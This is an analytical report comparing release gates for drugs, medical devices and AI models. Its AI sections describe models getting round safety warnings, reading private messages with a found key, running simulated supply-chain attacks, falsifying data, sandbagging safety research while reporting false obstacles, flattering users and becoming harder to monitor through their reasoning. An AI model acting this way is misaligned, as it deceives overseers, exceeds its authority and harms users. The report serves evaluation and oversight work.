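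The margins in such trials would not have prevented a decline. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) examined 174 trials and estimated how likely a treatment that passed was to be worse than the old one. This depends on how many of the treatments entering the trials are worse. If 69% are, the median chance is 56%, and averaged over all the trials, passing reduces the share of worse treatments only to 52%. Researchers chose stricter margins when more was at stake. The median chance is 41% in trials that measured deaths and 58% in the others.

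Gladstone and Vach point to two reviews, one of them their own, that found an average true effect close to zero. This suggests that about half of new treatments are better than the old ones, so gains and losses roughly cancel. If so, drug trials have avoided a general decline mainly because of the quality of the drugs companies test, and less because of the margins. That protection would disappear in a field where most new drugs were slightly worse than the old ones. The studies pool trials from many fields and do not follow any one chain of drugs, so they could miss a decline in a particular field.

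Some specialists still worry about creep in their own fields. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of trials of migraine-prevention drugs, considers it a real risk because several similar drugs compete. It recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled trials, which would give later trials a fixed reference point.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market without a clinical trial. Under the 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a *predicate*. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and so on back to devices sold before the law took effect in 1976. A finding of equivalence means only that the FDA considers the device at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

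*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. In July 2008 the FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip joint in which metal moves against metal, without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. Two months after the clearance, an Australian registry of joint replacements reported that surgeons were having to replace the implant unusually often. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in 2009. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the implants were replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device from the rest of the world that year.

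The problem went well beyond one product. According to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012), more than 500,000 patients in the United States received metal-on-metal hips, which had entered the market through 510(k). One type failed in nearly half of patients within six years. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) describes how failure could cause pain, further operations and, for some patients, permanent loss of mobility.

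The case shows that a long chain of equivalence claims can end with a much worse product, but it isn't clear that small losses added up along the way. Many of the earlier devices were never studied for safety or effectiveness, so no series of failure rates exists to show whether the decline was gradual or sudden. The account in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) suggests it was sudden. The ASR XL combined three features for which the manufacturer had cited separate predicates. Each feature had already been used in another device, but nobody had tested the combination in patients, and the implant shed metal particles.

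A gate that measured failure rates would have been more likely to catch this than one that compared designs. But an AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing a model's long-term memory, wider permissions and ability to run all day in separate comparisons, and then releasing an agent with all three.

The FDA's rules also allowed a manufacturer to cite as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had ruled against it. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep comparing candidates with a version it had withdrawn for safety reasons.

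Lefkovich and Rothenberg use the term *predicate creep* for a gradual change in a device's technology or purpose over many clearances, whether or not the device becomes less safe. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through 50 devices in 15 regulatory categories, including forceps, freezing probes and an operating table. The robot was very different from its ancestors, but that does not show that it was less safe. Surgical meshes have similarly complex ancestries. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 through 771 links to earlier products.

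Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that laboratory tests control the risk from small changes in most cases, but the tests can do so only if manufacturers carry them out and report them. They describe an earlier study of robotic surgery systems and their predicates, in which 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% with no supporting data.

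## What recent AI releases show

OpenAI has explained several recent release decisions in enough detail to show roughly which rule it followed. It held back one model after its tests showed that the model had become worse than its predecessor. It released others that were worse in some respects, either because it had no test for the decline or because it judged that improvements elsewhere made up for it.

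### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

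Most of the evidence before the release favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version while the rest kept the old one seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this had been the wrong call.

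OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Staff had discussed the risk, and some researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not part of the release process. At the time, OpenAI blocked launches over safety risks such as serious misuse, but did not formally treat a model's personality as a reason to block one.

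The A/B test compared the new model with its predecessor, but it measured whether users liked the answers. People often enjoy flattery, so sycophancy could raise the new model's score. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Neither a non-regression gate nor a fixed threshold could have stopped the update without a test for sycophancy. If OpenAI had run such a test, comparing the update with the previous model would probably have been enough, since users noticed the change within days. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked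 good.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was testing behaviour far more widely by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI describes the model as "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations, which is how a developer would report passing a non-regression gate. The table shows some of the conduct results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
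|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a block by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

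OpenAI designed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and hid a second copy of each answer in the test infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that infrastructure alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI ran both models without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on this test do not prove that the model would respect every boundary in real work.

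For the coding simulation, OpenAI replayed its employees' past tasks and had each model produce the next step, while another AI simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded each model's actions. A severe flag means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer of these flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

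A fixed threshold could have allowed or blocked the release of GPT-6 Astra, depending on where it was set. The rate of severe flags was 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. Only the new model would have met a limit of 0.1%, and neither would have met a limit of 0.05%.

Although the total was lower, GPT-6 Astra received more flags for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys. In one simulated task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

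Evidence beyond the Hugging Face break-in also suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was a weak point of comparison. When OpenAI introduced the model, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that it was too willing to override users' restrictions and had "a lying problem". GPT-6 Astra did much better but still tried to get round warnings 19% of the time. OpenAI points out that most of those cases were low-stakes and that other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of them in real use.

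### A decline that OpenAI accepted

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain such signs, and that Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but one that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra. OpenAI called the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial.

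A non-regression gate that covered monitorability separately would have blocked the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model because other tests showed it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. The French "overall at least as good" rule allows some trade-offs like this.

The loss weakens some of the evidence for the gain. In the coding simulation, OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This would explain the whole improvement only if the share of severe misbehaviour the monitor caught was less than half as large for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a very large drop. GPT-6 Astra also improved on the planted-target test, where the misbehaviour is an attack and does not have to be inferred from the model's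 reasoning.

In the same document, OpenAI promised that for future models it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". By this it means evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training.

The pledge does not give a value for the limit or specify which measurement it applies to. OpenAI said only that it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months. The word "further" suggests a frozen-reference gate, with GPT-6 Astra as the reference version. But without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell when a model has reached the limit, and the exception would let OpenAI exceed it if the company had other evidence of good behaviour.

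Such a limit is likely to matter. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that as a model gets better at predicting text during its initial training, it can do more without writing down its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over its reasoning. Pachocki concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. With a steady trend like this, losses add up from one model to the next. OpenAI warned in September that if similar declines continued, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

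### Declines outside OpenAI's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the effects of GPT-6 Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real systems. In some runs, it carried out a *supply-chain attack*, inserting malicious code into software that other people use. To gain the simulated developers' trust, it created fake identities and made genuine contributions first.

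OpenAI's system card included early results from this test. GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The summary did not compare the model with its predecessors on this test. AISI's comparison appeared on 28 September, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, more than three weeks after the release. In that comparison, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The older GPT-5.5 was tested in a smaller set of runs and never completed the attack.

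| Test of attacks outside the assigned task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: planted targets inside the test infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: simulated software projects on the internet | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A developer using only OpenAI's test would release GPT-6 Astra, while one using only AISI's would hold it back. The results may differ because OpenAI built its test around a known failure of earlier models, which tends to favour a successor. OpenAI says it did not train the model on planted targets like those in the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have reduced attacks on test infrastructure more than attacks on outside projects. GPT-6 Astra may also have attacked the outside projects because it had worked out that they were simulated, though AISI could not yet say how much this influenced the results.

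Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour, so customers who define a task precisely face less risk. But GPT-6 Astra also did not always wait for permission. In AISI's tests, it often asked the user before acting, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considered such low rates weak evidence about the model's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

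Another decline became known after the release. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model doing poor work on AI safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It met about 10% of the grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others. When the researchers told it to be careful, the gap grew by half. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this problem.

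OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and AISI had found no sabotage of safety research in its own tests before the release. It is unclear why the model did this. Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, who sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. As with GPT-4o, people who worked with the model noticed a change that the release tests had missed. OpenAI could add its matched tasks to those tests and compare every later model on them.

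### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and cancelled it on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports one improvement, which was that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

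Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model missed the "bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. The reported evidence is a comparison with the previous model, although "bar" suggests a fixed threshold, and Jain did not give a number. Writing about training after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly referred to stronger alignment "thresholds" and "higher bars" for the safety of training environments, without giving a number for either.

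The cheaper Sol models are a clue to OpenAI's standard for release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives failure rates for three models that OpenAI did release.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

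OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol days before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Sol got round warnings at a rate of 64.4%, so if OpenAI applied one fixed limit on this behaviour to all its models, the limit must have been at least 64.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was almost the same, at 64%, but OpenAI had updated some of its tests in between, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

Comparing each new model with its predecessor in the same line would explain these decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better than GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI released it the day after the cancellation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may still have used a fixed threshold if it covered other behaviour, such as honest reporting, or if it was stricter for Astra. A stricter standard for the most capable model would make sense, since each of its failures can do more damage.

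Whichever rule OpenAI applied, the cancellation kept a worse model from becoming the baseline for the next release. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause of the problems, and reward the correct behaviour in further training.

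### GPT-6.2 Astra: similar on most tests, worse on some

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following November and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th. In the card's highlights, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The card has a separate section on "blocker deception".

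The new model had also become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. A developer that finds a decline can sometimes fix it without cancelling the release, but must then retest the model. A stricter refusal policy can reduce harmful answers but also make the model less useful for legitimate work.

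A rule that allowed no decline on any behaviour would have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI must have accepted some declines, either within a margin or as part of an overall judgement. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had cancelled another model, partly because that model reported its work less honestly than its predecessor. Astra's decline in honest reporting may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have been reassured that Astra did not also get worse at staying within its authority. If OpenAI published a margin for honest reporting, outsiders could check whether it had judged both models by the same standard.

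OpenAI charges developers 20% less for the text GPT-6.2 Astra reads and writes than it did for GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. A customer who checks the work may well find these gains worth a slightly higher rate of incomplete reports, but they are worth less to a customer who relies on the model's account of what it did.

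GPT-6.2 Astra was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI released it about eleven weeks after promising not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit, which it did not define. The release therefore does not show that OpenAI broke the promise. Mowshowitz says monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but argues that OpenAI seems to have no plan for reversing the trend. In September, OpenAI had said it was investigating whether it could undo the increase in GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning, and was looking for other ways to monitor its models.

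The version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, released later in November, also had mixed results. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports fewer invented facts but slightly more needless refusals. On harmful requests that combine text and images, the model did better than GPT-6 Sol in every category except extremism, where it was slightly worse.

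### Whether the Astra line shows creep

The table shows how each model's behaviour changed from its predecessor's. GPT-6.2 Astra is compared with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release.

| Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within the assigned task | Better on OpenAI's tests, worse on AISI's | Worse | Similar on most tests |
| Reporting its work honestly | Better | Worse | Worse at mentioning obstacles |
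| Resisting jailbreaks | Better | – | Worse, then partly corrected |
| Being easy to monitor through its reasoning | Worse | – | Worse on some tests |

Most of these changes are not creep. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly in honest reporting and resistance to jailbreaks, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost some of those gains. On OpenAI's coding test, a later model would have to misreport four times as often as GPT-6 Astra to do as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol. Creep could still occur if OpenAI releases several more models with losses like GPT-6.2 Astra's and compares each only with the one before.

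Monitorability comes closer to creep, because it declined in both of the models that OpenAI released. The trend also began earlier, since GPT-5.6 Sol already had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.5. But creep strictly means losses small enough to pass a gate, and OpenAI described the decline in GPT-6 Astra as substantial. OpenAI disclosed the loss and released the model anyway, so a published limit on the total decline might have changed the decision, but more precise tests would not have.

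Two releases are too few to establish a trend in any behaviour, and outsiders cannot extend the comparison with scores from older system cards. OpenAI warns that it changes its policies, graders and test sets over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. It does rerun some earlier models on its current tests, and GPT-5.5 appears beside GPT-6 Astra in several of them. If OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in every such comparison for the next few years, readers could see the total change since that model as well as the change from the previous release.

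### How Google and Anthropic report their results

Google relies even more on comparisons with the previous model. Its model cards for Gemini list safety results as changes from an earlier version, without the underlying failure rates. In 2025, for example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, then in preview, did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash at following Google's content rules for text prompts and 9.6% worse for prompts with images. Google attributed the difference partly to false alarms by its automated graders.

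A reader can use results in this form to apply a non-regression gate but not a fixed threshold. A rise of four percentage points could take a failure rate from 1% to 5%, which is five times the old rate, or from 30% to 34%, which is only about 13% higher. Google also revises its tests between models, so readers cannot reliably add up the changes from one card to the next.

Anthropic's system cards from 2025 give more of the underlying figures. Anthropic reported the percentage of direct harmful requests that each new Claude model handled safely, with a margin of error, next to the percentages for several earlier models. It also used an AI system to test the models for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy, and plotted the scores of several versions together. In a 2026 review of GPT-5.6, Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's card lacked much of the alignment testing he would expect from Anthropic.

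When a developer publishes failure rates for the candidate model and several earlier versions on the same test, readers can compare the candidate with a threshold of their own, with the latest earlier version, and with the best one. They still need to know which result would have stopped the release, because the scores do not show that.

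## Whether a fixed threshold can be set for value-laden behaviour

Whether a developer can set a fixed threshold for value-laden behaviour depends on the behaviour. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not invent test results, so the threshold for how often it does so can be close to zero. People disagree about how often a model should refuse borderline requests and what makes an answer about abortion balanced, so a threshold for either is harder to justify.

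| Kind of behaviour | Example | Threshold it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always wrong | Inventing results | A maximum rate near zero |
| Can go wrong in two directions | Refusing too much or too little | A limit on each fault |
| Contested between people | Political balance | A limit that depends on the chosen definition |
| A disposition | Candour | Several limits, plus a judgement of the whole |

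A non-regression gate requires only that a candidate be no worse than its predecessor, so the developer does not have to say how much of a behaviour is right. But if the candidate is better in one respect and worse in another, the developer still has to decide which matters more.

### Conduct that is almost always wrong

A model that reports the results of a test it never ran is nearly always misbehaving. A developer can leave exceptions, such as a user asking for made-up data to fill a sample chart, out of the test set. The ideal rate of such reports is then zero, and the threshold sets how close to zero the developer must show the model's rate to be.

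If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%. For small *p*,

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

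| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A developer that runs only the minimum number of tests will reject many good models. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks and 3,000 tests, a model that fails once in 3,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of passing, even though its failure rate is a third of the limit. If the developer instead runs 10,000 tests and decides beforehand to allow up to four failures, that model passes about 76% of the time, with the same protection against bad models.

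The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, it has 3,000 results, but they mostly show how the model behaves in those 30 situations.

Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra was large enough to check a limit of this kind. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so Apollo could be 95% confident that the rate on that task was below about 0.26%. The model would have met a limit of 0.3% but not one of 0.1%.

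### Behaviour that can go wrong in two directions

A model that refuses every request never helps an attacker, so it would pass any limit on harmful answers, but it would be useless. The developer therefore needs a second limit, on needless refusals. Suppose it can train a candidate to be more or less cautious, with these invented results:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
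|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 12% |
| Moderate | 3% | 6% |
| Lenient | 8% | 2% |

If the limits are 4% for harmful answers and 7% for needless refusals, only the moderate version passes. The three versions lie on a trade-off curve, along which reducing one fault increases the other. A model that was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones would have a better curve, and might answer 1% of the harmful requests while refusing only 6% of the harmless ones. A developer that measures only harmful answers cannot tell this model from the cautious one.

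The rates of wrongly refused and wrongly answered requests cannot both reach zero, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. In setting a limit for each rate, the developer therefore decides how many nurses it is willing to turn away to stop one poisoner, and it cannot work that out from test results.

A model can also be needlessly harsh, and praise is sometimes deserved, so the right amount of praise isn't zero. But a developer can show the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and the difference between the faults it lists should be zero. The tone might reasonably be gentler for the author. This test would miss a model that praises everyone's essays too much, so the developer also needs some essays that are known to be bad.

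### Political balance

Anthropic uses a similar design to test political balance, as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader checks whether the model gave both sides equally detailed and well-supported help, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. These are the results for the four models with figures on all three measures:

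| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Only GPT-5 and Llama 4 would have failed a threshold of 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have failed a threshold of 95%, although Anthropic considers it about as even-handed as the three models that scored higher.

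A model's score depends on how demanding the definition of balance is, so a score of 95% means little without that definition. Anthropic points out that models would rarely pass if both answers had to use a word such as "although" in the same position, whereas a test that compared only the length of the answers would miss subtler bias. It looked for a definition between these extremes that would detect bias without "setting an impossibly high bar". Its definition of balance therefore depended partly on what models can achieve.

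It is also unclear how often a model should acknowledge opposing views. Anthropic treats a higher rate as a sign that the model considers counterarguments more often. But someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want opposing views in it, so a rate of 100% would probably be too high.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test that defines bias differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions written from different political perspectives, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. An AI grader looks for five faults:

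1. The model dismisses the user's political view.
2. It echoes and amplifies the user's slant.
3. It presents a political opinion as its own.
4. It covers one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one.
5. It refuses a political question without good reason.

The grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. From a sample of real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias.

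OpenAI could call GPT-5 an improvement on its own earlier models, even though it ranked fifth of six in Anthropic's test. These findings are compatible because the tests use different comparisons and different definitions of bias. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 with little reasoning and no system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. But a regulator that wanted a fixed threshold would have to choose one of the tests, and that choice could determine whether GPT-5 passed. Both tests also focus on American politics, so a passing score is weak evidence of how a model would handle an Indian election.

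OpenAI also created reference answers to show what it considers objective, but even these did not score zero, so the company's own examples would fail a threshold of zero. A developer could instead set the threshold slightly above the reference answers' score, for example at 0.05 if they averaged 0.03. That threshold would stay the same even if the next model were more biased, although it would still reflect OpenAI's idea of objectivity.

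Graders disagree even when given the same instructions. In a similar comparison of paired answers, Anthropic found that human graders agreed 85% of the time. AI graders agreed more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%.

More consistent graders are not necessarily more accurate, since two AI models may share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders Claude and GPT-5 also differed over vague answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude rejected such pairs because the tested model had not done what the user asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model, so the choice of grader could matter most for a model whose fitness for release is already in doubt.

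### What experts can settle

Experts can help where a profession has relevant experience. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers and rating their safety.

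OpenAI measured the update in three ways. An AI grader scored it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, OpenAI estimated the change in real conversations, and clinicians rated more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. The table shows how much less often the new model's answers fell short of OpenAI's guidelines or the clinicians considered them undesirable.

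| Area | AI grader, against the earlier GPT-5 | Real conversations, against the earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first column is calculated from the shares of acceptable answers. On psychosis and mania, for example, the share rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%. The new model scored at least 91% in every area and the earlier GPT-5 no more than 77%, so a threshold of 90% would have separated them. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so this threshold would not mean that one real conversation in ten could go wrong.

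The clinicians found smaller improvements than the AI grader did. This may be because they used a different model for comparison, but the model may also have learned to satisfy the test. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model good answers and to track its performance, so the model could pick up wording that the grader rewards without improving as much at helping people. A developer that sets a threshold on such a score should also have experts who had no part in writing the guides rate a fresh sample of answers.

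A threshold also has to allow for disagreement between experts. OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Suppose each clinician departs at random from the profession's considered view in a share *e* of cases. Two clinicians agree if both follow that view or both depart from it, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 74% gives an *e* of about 15%. A single clinician would then reject about 15% of a perfect model's answers, so a threshold of 5% rejected answers would block every model. A majority vote of three clinicians would wrongly reject about 6%, and a majority vote of five about 3%.

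Voting among clinicians helps only if their disagreements are random. They may instead belong to two schools, one that prefers to tell a patient plainly that a belief is false and another that avoids confrontation. A larger panel would then show only which school had more members on it.

A developer can also base the threshold on how human professionals perform. It could mix clinicians' answers with the model's and not tell the graders which are which. If the graders reject 15% of the clinicians' answers, the developer could require that they reject no more than 15% of the model's. The threshold is then based on professional practice and does not depend on the model's predecessor.

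Matching professionals may still not be enough, because a fault in a popular model can affect many more people than a therapist sees. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people per 100 million users. No profession has comparable authority on political balance. Journalists, civil servants and political scientists all have some claim to set the standard, but many users would distrust any of them.

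Setting the threshold on real conversations would avoid artificially hard tests, but the relevant conversations are difficult to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In 100,000 messages, it would flag nine of the ten real cases and about 100 other messages. A failure rate based on the flagged messages would mostly describe conversations with people who were not in crisis.

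OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. It has also introduced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In a later update, OpenAI describes work to help ChatGPT detect signs of risk that emerge gradually. Tests of single answers can miss these signs because each message may look harmless on its own.

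### Candour and other dispositions

Candour, too, can only be judged across many answers. A candid adviser admits mistakes, volunteers bad news and does not mislead by omission. A model that never makes a false statement can still lack candour if it describes the work it finished and leaves out the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from its reports.

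A developer can break a value-laden behaviour into parts and score each one. Microsoft plans to do this with the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI's draft rules for its MAI models, which it published in September 2026. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the first version of the tests covers 15 behaviours, from transparency to support for human autonomy. Microsoft splits each behaviour into attributes that a grader can score in a single answer.

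One scenario tests whether a model can stop a file transfer without undoing completed steps unasked. Others test whether it makes clear that it is artificial when a user seeks an emotional bond, and whether it declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for someone. The tests also check for false reassurance and unsupported claims about causes.

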